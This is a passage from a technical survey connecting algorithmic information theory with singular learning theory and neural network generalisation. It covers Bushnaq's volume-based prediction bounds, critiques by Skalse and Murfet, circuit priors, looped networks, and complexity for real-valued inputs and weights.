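In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) works with volume directly and derives a bound on prediction error, first for programs and then for networks. A learner sees an input $x_n$, predicts whether its label $y_n$ is 0 or 1, and then sees the label. A program $\mu$ generates each label from its input, possibly with some randomness.

The learner treats every string of $T$ bits as a program and gives each the prior weight $2^{-T}$. It runs all of them on $x_n$, reads each output as a probability for the label, and averages these probabilities. After each label it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The probabilities that it assigned to the labels then multiply to

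$$\prod_{n=1}^N P(y_n\mid x_n,\text{earlier data}) = \sum_p 2^{-T}\prod_{n=1}^N p(y_n\mid x_n)$$

where $p(y_n\mid x_n)$ is the probability that program $p$ gives to the label. Let $|\mu|$ be the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. By a textbook theorem, the strings that behave like $\mu$ have a combined weight of at least $2^{-|\mu|}$, provided that $T$ is at least $|\mu|$. If we drop all other strings from the sum and take $-\log_2$, we find that the learner loses at most $|\mu|$ bits more than $\mu$ in total. This is the dominance argument for the universal prior again, with a uniform prior over strings of one length.

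Bushnaq then makes the learner computable by limiting every program's running time and memory. The true source $\mu$ may exceed these limits, so the comparison is now with any predictor $\mu^*$ that stays within them:

$$\text{loss of the learner} \le \text{loss of } \mu^* + |\mu^*|$$

If $\mu^*$ takes 10,000 bits to describe and loses 0.2 bits per label, the learner loses at most 0.21 bits per label over a million labels. Changing the reference machine adds the length of an interpreter to the description, as before, but running the interpreter also takes more time and memory. Simulating $t$ steps takes on the order of $t\log t$ steps, and the memory grows by a constant factor.

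For networks, Bushnaq replaces the sum over programs with a uniform average over weight settings $\theta$ in a cube. The inputs are now vectors of real numbers, and $f_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the network with weights $\theta$ gives to label $y$ on input $x$. For any reference setting $\theta^*$, $A(\theta^*,\epsilon)$ is the share of the cube in which the network's log probabilities differ from those of $\theta^*$ by at most $\epsilon$ bits, for both labels and every possible input.

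If we keep only this part of the average, each remaining network gives every label at least $2^{-\epsilon}$ times the probability that $\theta^*$ gives it. The learner's probabilities therefore multiply to at least

$$A(\theta^*,\epsilon)\;2^{-N\epsilon}\prod_{n=1}^N f_{\theta^*}(y_n\mid x_n)$$

Taking $-\log_2$ gives the bound

$$\text{loss of the learner} \le \text{loss of } \theta^* + N\epsilon - \log_2 A(\theta^*,\epsilon)$$

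The last term is the volume's code length, which takes the place of program length. Suppose it is 500 bits for $\epsilon=0.001$. Over 100,000 labels, the learner loses at most 600 bits more than $\theta^*$, or 0.006 bits per label. Over 1,000 labels, the bound is 501 bits, or about half a bit per label, which is a weak guarantee because blind guessing loses only one bit per label. One can choose $\epsilon$ freely, and the best choice tends to get smaller as the number of labels grows.

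This bound holds for any inputs in any order, because the networks in $A(\theta^*,\epsilon)$ agree with $\theta^*$ on every possible input. The standard theorems of singular learning theory, by contrast, assume that all inputs are independent draws from one source. Each label must still depend only on its own input. If some inputs can never occur, such as pictures above a certain brightness, leaving them out of the definition of $A$ may enlarge the set and tighten the bound.

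Agreement on every input is a stricter condition than a low average loss, so it takes a longer code. If $\theta^*$ matches the true source exactly, every setting counted in $A(\theta^*,\epsilon)$ has an expected loss of at most $\epsilon$, so $-\log_2 A$ is at least as large as $-\log_2 V$, although Bushnaq guesses that it tends to be smaller. In a model where every weight matters, log probabilities change in proportion to a small change in the weights, while the expected loss changes with its square. $A$ then shrinks as $\epsilon^d$ and $V$ only as $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so for small $\epsilon$ the stricter condition takes about twice as many bits.

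Bushnaq's motivating case is a classifier that learns from photographs of animals outdoors and then has to classify animals indoors. The bound limits only the total loss over both stages. Suppose two groups of settings agree on all outdoor pictures and disagree on all indoor ones. If the wrong group fills $2^{-400}$ of the cube and the right one $2^{-500}$, the outdoor pictures leave the odds at $2^{100}$ to one in favour of the wrong group. The learner then starts the indoor stage with almost all its probability on wrong answers, and needs about 100 bits of evidence to overcome these odds. The bound allows this because the resulting losses fit within its 500 bits.

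The derivation also assumes exact Bayesian averaging over all weights, which nobody can carry out for a large network and which may differ a lot from gradient descent. The bound holds for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and it is useful only if the parameter settings that produce a good predictor fill enough of the cube.

### Do short programs fill a large volume?

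Bushnaq states two conjectures that would link programs to networks. The first is that a bounded universal machine predicts nearly as well as any network it has the time and memory to simulate, with added error that depends on how long it takes to describe the architecture. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true. The second is the converse, that Bayesian learning on a network predicts nearly as well as any bounded program, with added error that depends on how long it takes to describe the machine inside the network. If both held, switching from programs to networks would be much like switching from one programming language to another.

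Bushnaq thinks that, for architectures in general, a function with a short program need not have a large volume. Take a fully connected layer whose weights are drawn independently from the same prior. Reordering the outputs turns each setting of the weights that copies 1,000 bits into an equally probable setting that outputs them in a different order. Copying therefore has the same volume as each of the other possible orders. There are $1000!$ orders in total and their volumes sum to at most one, so each volume is at most about $2^{-8529}$. Copying has a very short program, but its code length by volume is at least 8,529 bits.

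An architecture that can simulate a universal machine might do better. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who applies singular learning theory to networks, doubted this in the discussion of *Proof idea*, Bushnaq's earlier sketch. With a countable set of hypotheses, program length enters the bound on a Bayesian learner's excess loss only if one gives each program $p$ a prior probability of $2^{-|p|}$. With continuous network weights, the prior contributes only a constant, while the leading term, $\lambda\log n$, grows with the number of examples, $n$. Murfet therefore saw no automatic link between $\lambda$ and Kolmogorov complexity.

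Bushnaq replied that a uniform prior over weights can create the link without anyone choosing it. In a transformer that runs repeatedly on its own output, some layers can simulate a universal machine and others can store its program. A shorter program leaves more of the storage weights free to vary, so it occupies a larger volume of weight space.

The difficulty is keeping the free weights from disturbing the calculation, whatever their values. Bushnaq's construction uses large negative offsets to keep unused storage neurons off, and it has to fix several weights for every bit of the program, and more in wider networks. *From SLT to AIT* reports the same obstacle, a factor above 1 in front of the program's length. Because the length is in an exponent, this factor changes the prior greatly. If each program bit required ten bits of fixed weights, a 100-bit program would get $2^{1000}$ times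 the prior probability of a 200-bit one, whereas the universal prior gives it $2^{100}$ times as much.

Murfet pointed out, and Bushnaq agreed, that even a perfect construction would only give an upper bound on $\lambda$. The network can always simulate a machine that runs the program, but other weight settings may compute the same function and leave more weights free.

### Skalse's polynomial

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that a low learning coefficient need not go with a simple function at all. The example is a learner with 15 weights that fits polynomials:

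$$f(x)=\theta_1x^4+\theta_2\theta_3x^3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}$$

The functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit the single data point $(1,1)$. Skalse concludes that $x^4$ has the lowest $\lambda$ and that the learner would prefer it, although the constant is intuitively the best guess. A product is zero if any factor is zero, so a setting for $x^4$ can leave most of its weights free, while a setting for the constant must keep the product of all five of the last weights equal to 1.

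The value of $\lambda$ is actually 5/2 for all five functions. Comparing them requires a loss over many values of $x$, because they all fit perfectly at $x=1$. Such a loss is below $\epsilon$ only if each of the five coefficients is within about $\sqrt\epsilon$ of its target. Each coefficient then adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, whether its target is 0 or 1 and however many weights are multiplied to produce it. The volume still favours $x^4$ over the constant, but only by a factor that grows as $(\ln 1/\epsilon)^4$.

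The example works with a small change, to $f(x)=\theta_1^3+\theta_2x^4$. The constant 1 then has $\lambda=1$ and $x^4$ has $\lambda=2/3$. At $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, $\theta_1$ can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero when the target is $x^4$, but must be within about 0.0003 of 1 when the target is the constant. The function $x^4$ therefore gets about 300 times as much volume. So Skalse is right that the way a model combines its weights can make $\lambda$ lower for a complicated function than for a simple one.

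In the comments on the post, Murfet accepts that $\lambda$ and $K$ measure different things. $K$ is a property of the function, while $\lambda$ depends on the model and measures how many bits it takes to halve the loss once a nearly correct setting is known. With $\lambda=65$, reducing the loss by a factor of 1,024 takes about 650 bits, not counting the bits needed to find that first setting.

Murfet also separates the question of how models with too many weights can generalise at all from that of why neural networks do so on natural data. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first question. It reduces the second to why $\lambda$ is low for networks on such data, which nobody has explained. Skalse accepts this reduction but expects more from studying the parameter-function map itself.

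Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objects to the charge that the theory leaves out this map, because $\lambda$ depends on the map, the prior and the source of the data. By Watanabe's theorem, the average error of Bayesian learning after $n$ independent examples is about $\lambda/n$ for large $n$. For the network with 100 neurons and 10,000 examples, that is at most 0.0065 in natural-log units, compared with 0.055 if every weight mattered. But the theorem takes $\lambda$ as given. A model with a low $\lambda$ for $x^4$ learns $x^4$ quickly, and whether that is useful depends on how often such functions occur in the world.

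Liam Carroll, who wrote an introduction to the theory, calls the polynomial pathological and expects $\lambda$ and $K$ to be reasonably correlated in practice. Skalse expects the same for neural networks, but they disagree about whether the theory explains the correlation. Idle neurons explain part of the correlation, since a function that a small network can compute has a low $\lambda$ in a larger one. However, this is a preference for direct simplicity and does not by itself favor repetition.

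### Uniform priors over circuits

Feedforward networks resemble circuits more than programs, so Kaarel Hänni proposes in *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff* that circuit size may be a better standard for them than program length. The ideal learner would start from a prior that favours small Boolean circuits and update it on the examples. A network resembles this learner only if a uniform prior over all circuits up to some size behaves like that prior. Hänni considers it an open problem whether this holds and thinks it could fail, for example if the size limit is too large.

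A uniform prior over circuits may not favour simple functions, because nearly all circuits up to a given size have the maximum size. In a circuit with seven inputs, the twentieth gate can be one of 16 types and can take each of its two inputs from 26 sources, namely the seven circuit inputs and the 19 earlier gates. There are therefore 10,816 times as many circuits with 20 gates as with 19, so a uniform prior can favour simple functions only if many large circuits leave most of their gates unused or redundant.

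If the last gate of a 20-gate circuit is the output, the probability that it reads the first two input bits directly, making all the other gates irrelevant, is $2/26^2$, or one in 338. With 1,000 gates, the last gate has 1,006 sources to choose from, and the probability falls to about one in 506,000. A short program keeps its share of $2^{-|p|}$ however long the strings are. These figures don't settle how much weight the function gets in larger circuits, because those circuits can also compute it indirectly, and nobody has worked out how much weight that adds.

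Hänni sees another difference between random weights and random circuits. His example is infinitely wide networks with random weights and inputs coded as −1 and 1. By his calculation, Bayesian learning on these networks amounts to fitting a weighted sum of parities of the input bits, though he considers the calculation unreliable. That would be more like fitting a polynomial than searching for a small circuit. He suspects that such networks do badly because they don't learn intermediate results, which circuits depend on. He is also unsure whether Bayesian learning on networks generalises as well as gradient training does.

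### Random weights in looped networks

Musat finds partial evidence that random weights in looped networks do not reproduce the universal prior, even though these networks can run programs and their smallest weight norm tracks $K$. Earlier work on networks without loops had positive results. The theorem concerns looped transformers whose $d$ weights are drawn independently from one distribution, which may change as the networks grow. Each weight is nonzero with probability $q$, so a network has $dq$ nonzero weights on average.

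If the expected number of nonzero weights, $dq$, grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its average. The probability of having fewer than half the expected number of nonzero weights is at most $4/(dq)$. For an expected million nonzero weights, this bound is four in a million.

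If $dq$ approaches a finite limit instead, almost every network is silent: it never emits a symbol and never halts, whatever the input. To do either, the network needs a memory neuron that has both a nonzero weight coming in and a nonzero weight leading to the output or halting signal. Each such pair has a probability of $q^2$, and there are at most $d$ possible pairs for each of the two signals. The probability that the network ever emits or halts is therefore at most

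$$2dq^2=\frac{2(dq)^2}{d}$$

With 1,000 nonzero weights expected among a billion, this is 0.2 per cent, and it approaches zero as $d$ grows.

The universal prior gives a fixed positive weight to every short program, but drawing networks in this way gives no comparable weight to small networks that produce output. The silent case rules out very sparse random networks. The other case, which is closer to ordinary practice, leaves room for a simplicity bias because it concerns the norm of the drawn network, not the function it computes. A network with a million nonzero weights can still compute a simple function if most of them have no effect. Musat leaves open whether the prior over functions is useful in this case and does not study random network sizes, which might also help.

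One could define a prior directly from the smallest norm instead of from random weights. Let $s_{\min}(f)$ be the smallest value of $s$, the norm measured in units of the smallest nonzero weight, among the looped networks that compute $f$. Musat observes that the obvious choice, a prior proportional to $\beta^{-s_{\min}(f)}$ for some number $\beta$ above 1, fails because these values add up to infinity whatever $\beta$ is. No rescaling can therefore turn them into probabilities.

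The logarithm in the minimum-norm theorem causes the problem. There are roughly $2^k$ functions with a complexity of about $k$ bits, and $s_{\min}$ for each is only about $k/\log_2 k$. Together they receive a weight of about

$$2^{\,k-(\log_2\beta)\,k/\log_2 k}$$

With $\beta=2^{20}$, each unit of $s$ subtracts 20 from the exponent. The exponent is negative for complexities below about a million bits, but above that it is positive and grows without limit. At $k=2^{40}$ it is $k/2$, so the functions of that complexity alone would have a weight of about $2^{550{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

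Musat's result on penalised training avoids this problem because it adjusts the penalty to the total code length of the data. A prior could similarly assign slightly more than $\log_2 s$ bits to each unit of $s$, which would make the sum finite. A prior that draws weights independently from one fixed distribution can't do this, because the number of bits it assigns to each weight doesn't depend on how many others are nonzero.

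## Continuous inputs, outputs and weights

Musat's networks read and write strings, and their weights have only a few possible values. Many other networks take measurements such as brightness or temperature, and most of the theory of learning treats weights as real numbers. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ is not directly defined for functions of real numbers, because it is the length of the shortest program that does a given task on strings. A real number generally has infinitely many digits, so a program can neither read the whole input nor finish printing the output. In addition, all programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many functions on the interval from 0 to 1 to number this way, so nearly all of them have no program.

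### A threshold at $k$ bits of precision

One of the simplest functions with a real parameter is a threshold on $[0,1]$:

$$f_t(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x\ge t\\ 0 & \text{if } x<t\end{cases}$$

If we keep only the first $k$ binary digits of $x$, there are $2^k$ possible inputs, and $f_t$ becomes an ordinary function on strings. With $t=1/2$, the program only has to return the first digit of $x$, so its length is the same whether inputs have ten digits or a million.

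Now suppose that coin flips determine the digits of $t$. We can recover the first $k$ digits of $t$ from any program that computes $f_t$ on $k$-digit inputs by searching for the smallest input with output 1. Those digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than $k$ bits, so the program can't be much shorter either, and each extra digit of precision adds about one bit to its minimum length.

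*Computational Power of Neural Networks* (Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann, 1997) classifies real numbers by how fast the shortest description of their first $k$ digits grows with $k$, when $k$ is given. The length of this description stays below a fixed bound exactly when the number is computable, as $1/2$ and $\pi/4$ are. If the digits are chosen by coin flips, the length grows as fast as $k$ with probability one.

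Some numbers are in between. Let digit $i$ of $t$ be 1 if the $i$th program halts and 0 otherwise. No program computes all these digits, but the first thousand need only about ten bits, which state how many of the first thousand programs halt. Given that count, we can run all thousand programs in parallel until that many have halted. The others never halt, so their digits are 0.

| Threshold | Extra bits for 1,000 digits | Extra bits for 1,000,000 digits |
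|---|---:|---:|
| $1/2$ or $\pi/4$ | 0 | 0 |
| Digits that list which programs halt | 10 | 20 |
| Digits from coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The extra bits are added to a program of fixed length. In the last two rows, they grow without limit, so no finite program computes the function at every precision.

Shaw and colleagues define $K(f)$, for a function $f$ with real outputs, as the length of the shortest program that can approximate $f$ to any requested precision. The program receives a whole number $a$ along with the input and must return a value within $1/a$ of the correct output, for every input and every $a$. A function that always returns $\pi/4$ is therefore simple, while one that always returns the same randomly chosen real number has infinite complexity, although 20 bits are enough to state that number to within a millionth.

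### How many digits the data can determine

With finite data, only the first few digits of a parameter matter. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of $n$ coin tosses are heads, and that a model assumes a probability $q$ close to $p$. Its code for the tosses is longer than the best possible one by about

$$\frac{n\,(q-p)^2}{2\ln 2\;p(1-p)}$$

bits. If $p$ is near 1/2 and $q$ is off by $1/\sqrt n$, this is about 2.9 bits, however large $n$ is. Stating $q$ to that precision takes about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits, and further digits soon take more bits to state than they save.

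The message about 1,000 tosses with 900 heads used ten bits for the bias, but half of $\log_2 1000$ is about five. With five bits, we can choose among the midpoints of 32 equal intervals, and the closest one to 0.9 is about 0.891. Using it makes the code for the tosses 0.7 bits longer but the whole message 4.3 bits shorter.

Jorma Rissanen, who introduced the MDL principle, proved the general rule in the 1980s. A model with $d$ parameters needs about $\tfrac d2\log_2 n$ bits to encode them, and no code does better to leading order, except at a negligible set of parameter values. A fair coin can be one of the exceptions, because a code can reserve a short message for it. The rule requires that $d$ stay fixed as $n$ grows, that the probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters, that different parameter values lead to distinguishable data, and that the usual estimates have errors of order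 $1/\sqrt n$.

A threshold violates the smoothness condition. From $n$ noise-free examples at random points, we learn only which of the $n+1$ intervals formed by the points contains $t$. Specifying all the labels therefore takes $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, without the factor of one half from the smooth case. A million examples determine about 20 binary digits of a threshold but only about ten of a coin's bias. A random threshold has infinite complexity, yet specifying its labels on these million examples takes at most about 20 bits more than for a threshold at 1/2.

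Neural networks often violate the other conditions. They may have more weights than examples, and many weight settings compute the same function. In the second case, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ replaces $d/2$ in the leading term when $n$ is large. For the network with 97 idle neurons out of 100, this lowers the term at 10,000 examples from about 7,300 bits to at most about 860.

### What exact weights can store

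A neural network whose weights are exact real numbers can compute more than any computer can. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) studies networks with a fixed number of neurons that feed their outputs back to one another. The inputs and outputs are bits, and only the weights and internal signals are real numbers. With rational weights, these networks are as powerful as Turing machines. A single irrational weight can make them more powerful. Given exponential time, networks with real weights can recognise any set of strings, including sets that no program can recognise.

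For every input length, some circuit gives the right answers. Siegelmann and Sontag encode these circuits, one after another, in the infinite base-9 expansion of one weight. A network of about 1,000 neurons reads the digits one at a time, finds the circuit for the length of its input, and simulates it. The encoding uses only even digits, which leaves gaps between numbers that begin with different digits, so neurons that respond continuously can tell those numbers apart.

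Some sets of strings need circuits of exponential size, and simulating those takes exponential time. In polynomial time, the networks recognise exactly the sets that have circuits of polynomial size, a class called P/poly. This class includes some uncomputable problems. For example, if the digits of a weight list which programs halt, a network given $n$ ones as input can look up whether the $n$th program halts.

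What the network can do depends on the complexity of its weights. Neither the neuron count nor the norm indicates this, because the number of neurons is fixed and the special weight always lies between 0 and 1. In $T$ steps, only a number of the weight's digits proportional to $T$ can affect the result. If these digits have a short description, a Turing machine that receives the description as advice can perform the same computation. Balcázar and colleagues prove that there is an infinite hierarchy of classes between computable weights and arbitrary real ones, each more powerful than the one below it. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) refines this hierarchy and extends the approach to networks whose weights change over time or whose random choices follow real-valued probabilities.

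The extra power depends on loops, which let the network read one digit after another. Feedforward networks of threshold gates with binary inputs gain little from exact weights. If their depth is fixed and their size grows polynomially with the input, they can compute the same families of functions whether their weights are real numbers or only −1, 0 and 1.

Siegelmann and Sontag defend real weights as a model of physical systems. For example, a spring's stiffness affects how it moves but need not be a computable number. They add that over any finite time, a rational value would produce the same qualitative behaviour, and that sufficiently small changes to a network don't affect its computation. So no experiment of limited length could distinguish such a network from one with rational weights. Musat considers infinite precision unrealistic for artificial networks, and cites estimates that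 a biological synapse stores only four or five bits.

### Inputs and the choice of grid

Suppose a program receives ever better approximations of a real input $x$ and has to decide whether $x\ge t$. If $x$ equals $t$, every approximation leaves both answers possible, so the program can never decide. Restricting $x$ to a grid of values removes this difficulty but requires choosing the grid.

Suppose a sensor measures light intensities from 1 to 1,000,000 units and stores each reading in ten bits. If the 1,024 steps are equal, each covers about 977 units, so thresholds at 100 and 500 fall within the same step and give the same function on the grid. If each step multiplies the intensity by 1.0136, those thresholds are 119 steps apart. Thresholds at 900,000 and 905,000 are five steps apart with equal steps but fall within the same step with multiplicative ones. Whether an error is small enough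 to ignore therefore depends on the coordinates used.

For discrete inputs, the choice of encoding matters little because, as Shaw and colleagues point out, switching between computable encodings of a countable set changes complexities by at most a constant. For real inputs, converting between coordinates may also require extra digits. For example, a change of one unit in intensity covers about 5 per cent of the logarithmic scale at the low end but less than a ten-millionth of it at the high end. If each scale runs from 0 to 1, converting a position on the logarithmic scale to the linear scale at the same precision can take about four extra digits. Converting in the other direction can take up to 16 at the low end.

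The scale a sensor uses for its readings affects the number of neurons and weights in a network more than it affects the length of a program. A program can compute logarithms to any precision with a short routine. A ReLU network with one hidden layer has to approximate the logarithm with straight segments. To stay within 0.01 of the natural logarithm between 1 and 1,000,000, it needs about 49 segments if their endpoints lie on the curve, and about one neuron for each segment. If the sensor already reports logarithms, the network only needs to copy its input.

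With many inputs, one must also choose a metric, a rule for how far apart two inputs are. For example, shifting a picture of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, one pixel to the right changes the colour of every pixel. A pixel-by-pixel comparison therefore puts the two pictures as far apart as possible, although a person would hardly see a difference.

### Rotating a pixel grid

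Symmetry can make a description much shorter, but a continuous symmetry is usually only approximate on a grid. For example, the pixels of a square picture all line up with the grid after a 90-degree turn, but not after a 45-degree turn.

Suppose each pixel has two whole-number coordinates, with the centre of the picture at $(0,0)$. A turn of 45 degrees moves the pixel at $(1,0)$ to about $(0.71,0.71)$, where the nearest pixel is $(1,1)$. It moves the pixel at $(2,0)$ to about $(1.41,1.41)$, which is also nearest to $(1,1)$, so one of the two colours is lost. A second turn moves $(1,1)$ to about $(0,1.41)$, which rounds to $(0,1)$. Two turns of 45 degrees should have moved $(2,0)$ to $(0,2)$, so the rounded rotations do not combine as rotations should.

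After one rotation of a large picture, about 17 per cent of the pixels receive no colour and another 17 per cent receive two. Blending neighbouring colours fills the gaps but blurs the picture, and rotating it back doesn't restore the original.

A function that recognises a shape at any angle can't simply store one table entry for each group of rotated pictures, because a square grid allows only quarter turns and reflections to be exact. For other angles, the function's description must either list exceptions or allow a tolerance. Rounding moves a point by at most 0.71 pixels, so a finer grid makes the errors smaller relative to the picture, but details the size of a pixel can still be distorted. Shifts by whole pixels are exact except at the edges, which is why sharing weights between positions works so well in convolutional networks. A shift by half a pixel causes the same rounding problem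 as a rotation that isn't a quarter turn.

### Outputs and probability densities

When outputs are real numbers, a model with continuous noise gives each exact value a probability of zero, so $-\log_2$ of the probability is infinite. One solution is to accept any prediction within a fixed tolerance. Another is a noise model, such as a bell curve centred on the network's prediction. The noise model has a probability density $p(y)$, and if we record outputs in small steps of size $\Delta$, the code length of an output $y$ is about

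$$-\log_2\big(p(y)\,\Delta\big) = -\log_2 p(y)+\log_2\frac1\Delta$$

The last term grows without limit as the steps shrink, but it is the same for every model, so only differences between code lengths are meaningful. The first term also changes with the units. Stating lengths in millimetres instead of metres adds about ten bits per observation for every model.

Suppose one weather model has typical errors of two degrees and another has typical errors of one degree, and each model's predicted error distribution is correct. The second model saves one bit per observation at every small step size. After 1,000 daily observations, it would give a shorter two-part code as long as its program was less than 1,000 bits longer.

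The formula fails when the noise is as small as the steps. A network that fits every example exactly could narrow its bell curve indefinitely, and $-\log_2 p(y)$ would fall without limit, although no real code is shorter than zero bits. The noise model therefore needs a minimum width of about $\Delta$.

The coordinates of the outputs can also change which model looks better. Suppose the true values are 1 and 1,000. Model A predicts 2 and 1,000, and model B predicts 1 and 1,010. The squared errors add up to 1 for A and 100 for B, so A is better. On a scale of base-2 logarithms, they add up to 1 for A and about 0.0002 for B, so B is better. This happens because squared error corresponds to a bell curve of fixed width, and a width that is fixed on one scale varies on the other. If we convert the densities along with the outputs, every model's code length changes by the same amount, so the models'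 ranking stays the same.

### Circuits that approximate a real function

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) includes the allowed error in its measure of complexity. Let $C(f,\epsilon)$ be the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest circuit that reads the binary digits of $x$ and returns $f(x)$ with a root-mean-square error of at most $\epsilon$. The function has rate $\gamma$ if $C(f,\epsilon)$ grows no faster than $\epsilon^{-\gamma}$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. With $\gamma=3$, reducing the error by a factor of ten may take a thousand times as many gates.

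Circuit size gives an upper bound on program length. There are at most $(3T^2)^T$ circuits with $T$ gates, so describing one with 1,000 gates takes at most about 21,500 bits. The bound can be very loose for long-running programs, because a circuit has to contain every step. Jacot expects circuit size to be a poor substitute for program length mainly when a program's running time is much longer than its description.

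On the network side, Jacot uses residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's values instead of replacing them. Their complexity is not the plain weight norm. In a simplified version, it is

$$R_{\mathrm{lin}}(\theta)=\sum_i|\theta_i|\,\Big\|\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial\theta_i}\Big\|$$

The second factor measures how strongly the output responds to a weight, averaged over the inputs. The incoming weights of an idle neuron therefore add nothing to $R_{\mathrm{lin}}$. Settings with different sums of squared weights can also have the same $R_{\mathrm{lin}}$, as the one-neuron settings $w=1,v=1$ and $w=2,v=0.5$ do.

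By a rough calculation, keeping about $R_{\mathrm{lin}}^2/\epsilon^2$ connections and removing the rest changes the output by about $\epsilon$. If $R_{\mathrm{lin}}=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, about 10,000 connections are enough, even if the original network had a trillion. To make the argument rigorous, Jacot uses a stricter measure, $R(\theta)$, which also accounts for how much later layers amplify errors.

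The theorem compares three quantities:

- $\|f\|_{M^\gamma}$ is the smallest $m$ with $C(f,\epsilon)\le(m/\epsilon)^\gamma$ for every $\epsilon$.
- $\|f\|_{R^\omega}$ is the smallest $r$ such that, for every $\epsilon$, some ResNet stays within $\epsilon$ of $f$ and has $R(\theta)\le r^\omega\epsilon^{1-\omega}$.
- $\|f\|_{C^\alpha}$ is the smallest $h$ with $|f(x)-f(y)|\le h\,|x-y|^\alpha$ for all inputs, a condition called Hölder continuity.

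For every $\omega$ above 1 and every small positive $\delta$, Jacot proves that

$$\|f\|_{M^{2\omega+\delta}}+\|f\|_{C^{1/\omega}}\;\lesssim\;\|f\|_{R^\omega}\;\lesssim\;\|f\|_{M_*^{\omega-\delta}}+\|f\|_{C^{1/(\omega-\delta)}}$$

where $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". The constant depends on $\omega$, $\delta$ and the numbers of inputs and outputs. The inputs must lie in a bounded box, and the networks may be as deep and wide as necessary. The star marks a stricter measure of circuits, which uses the largest error over all inputs and adds a penalty for depth.

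The exponents on the two sides differ by a factor of about two. For example, if $\omega=3$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, then, ignoring constants, a sufficiently smooth function with circuits of about 1,000 gates has a ResNet with $R$ of about 100, but converting this network back into a circuit may take a million gates. Minimising $R$ therefore guarantees only that the resulting circuit's size is at most roughly the square of the minimum.

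Jacot thinks the gap may arise because $R$ also measures how regular the intermediate steps are, while circuit size does not. The guarantee is better when a function is a chain of smooth functions. If each has ten inputs and is twice differentiable, the guaranteed rate is 6.5, compared with about 10 from the general theorem and an optimal rate of 5.

When $\gamma$ is above 2, the complexity of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their complexities. Jacot calls this regime "harder than Monte Carlo" because averaging random samples to an accuracy of $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, and circuit size grows faster than that as $\epsilon$ shrinks. One study of language models found that test error falls as $N^{-0.095}$ with $N$ examples, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 19 by Jacot's formula. Jacot hopes to use the bound on sums to prove that gradient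 descent finds nearly minimal circuits, but has not done so. The theorem is about the smallest possible $R$, not the result of training.

The threshold function is a difficult case for the theorem. A small circuit can compute it by comparing the digits of $x$ with a few stored digits of $t$, but the function is not Hölder continuous, because its output jumps. A ReLU network is continuous, so near the jump it must be wrong by at least 1/2 for some input, and $\|f\|_{R^\omega}$ is infinite. If only the average error matters, a steep ramp works well. A ramp of width 0.001 is exactly right on 99.9 per cent of the interval. The function is therefore either very simple or infinitely complex for networks, depending on whether we measure the average or the worst-case error.

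### Who chooses the tolerance and the coordinates?

Other work avoids the problem by keeping the data discrete. Shaw and colleagues take inputs from a countable set and outputs from a finite one, and let the network's score for each output be a rational number. They argue that real-valued scores would make the theory much more complicated for little practical benefit, since actual networks compute with finite precision. Musat lets the signals inside the network be rational numbers with any number of digits, since a program can calculate with fractions exactly. For pictures or sound, both approaches leave it to whoever built the camera or microphone to choose how to divide the signal into discrete values.

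The computer engineer Wei Dai raises a more basic question in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. Solomonoff's theory predicts strings of symbols, so how could it apply to people, whose perceptions consist of "qualia", the felt qualities of experience? One reply is that bits can represent any input, and another is that perceptions have some representation in the brain. A sceptic objects that if the brain computes with continuous quantities, bits might only approximate its reasoning. The response is that discrete systems can approximate analog ones as closely as one likes, and the sceptic accepts that twelve bits have always been enough for engineering.

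Twelve bits can distinguish 4,096 levels, but someone still has to choose where to place the levels, as with the light sensor. The replies also don't settle whether a representation in the brain captures everything about an experience, which is a question for the philosophy of mind.

Another commenter worries that Turing machines favour discrete theories over theories with continuous fields, such as Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, and suggests a reference machine that computes with real numbers. But if a program could contain any real number as a single symbol, that symbol could store unlimited information, as a weight can in Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, and program length would no longer measure simplicity.

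The number of observations can help determine the tolerance. Suppose a random threshold takes 20 bits plus one for each binary digit of precision, and another function takes 60 bits at every precision. The threshold is simpler up to 40 digits and more complex beyond that. Since $n$ noise-free examples determine only about $\log_2 n$ digits of a threshold, it would take around a trillion examples for the other function to become simpler. But this argument requires coordinates for the inputs and a noise model for the outputs, and the data alone do not determine either.

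For programs, a change of coordinates preserves part of the ranking. A computable conversion changes complexities by at most the length of its description plus the bits for any extra digits, so two functions keep their order if their complexities differ by more than that. A conversion that moves a random threshold to 1/2 must contain the digits of the threshold. The ranking is therefore stable only if the description includes the conversion, and researchers who count a network's weights do not normally count the design of the sensor.

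Code length also depends on the coordinates used for the weights. If a weight $w$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, it lies within 0.001 of zero with probability 0.001, which corresponds to a code length of about 10 bits. If instead $w=u^3$ and $u$ is uniform on the same interval, the probability is 0.1, or about 3.3 bits. The network can compute the same functions in both cases, but a function that needs a hundred weights that close to zero has a code length of about 1,000 bits under the first prior and 330 under the second. It is not known which rankings of networks by volume, norm or size would stay the same under all reasonable changes of tolerance, metric and coordinates, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

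## Experiments that sample random networks

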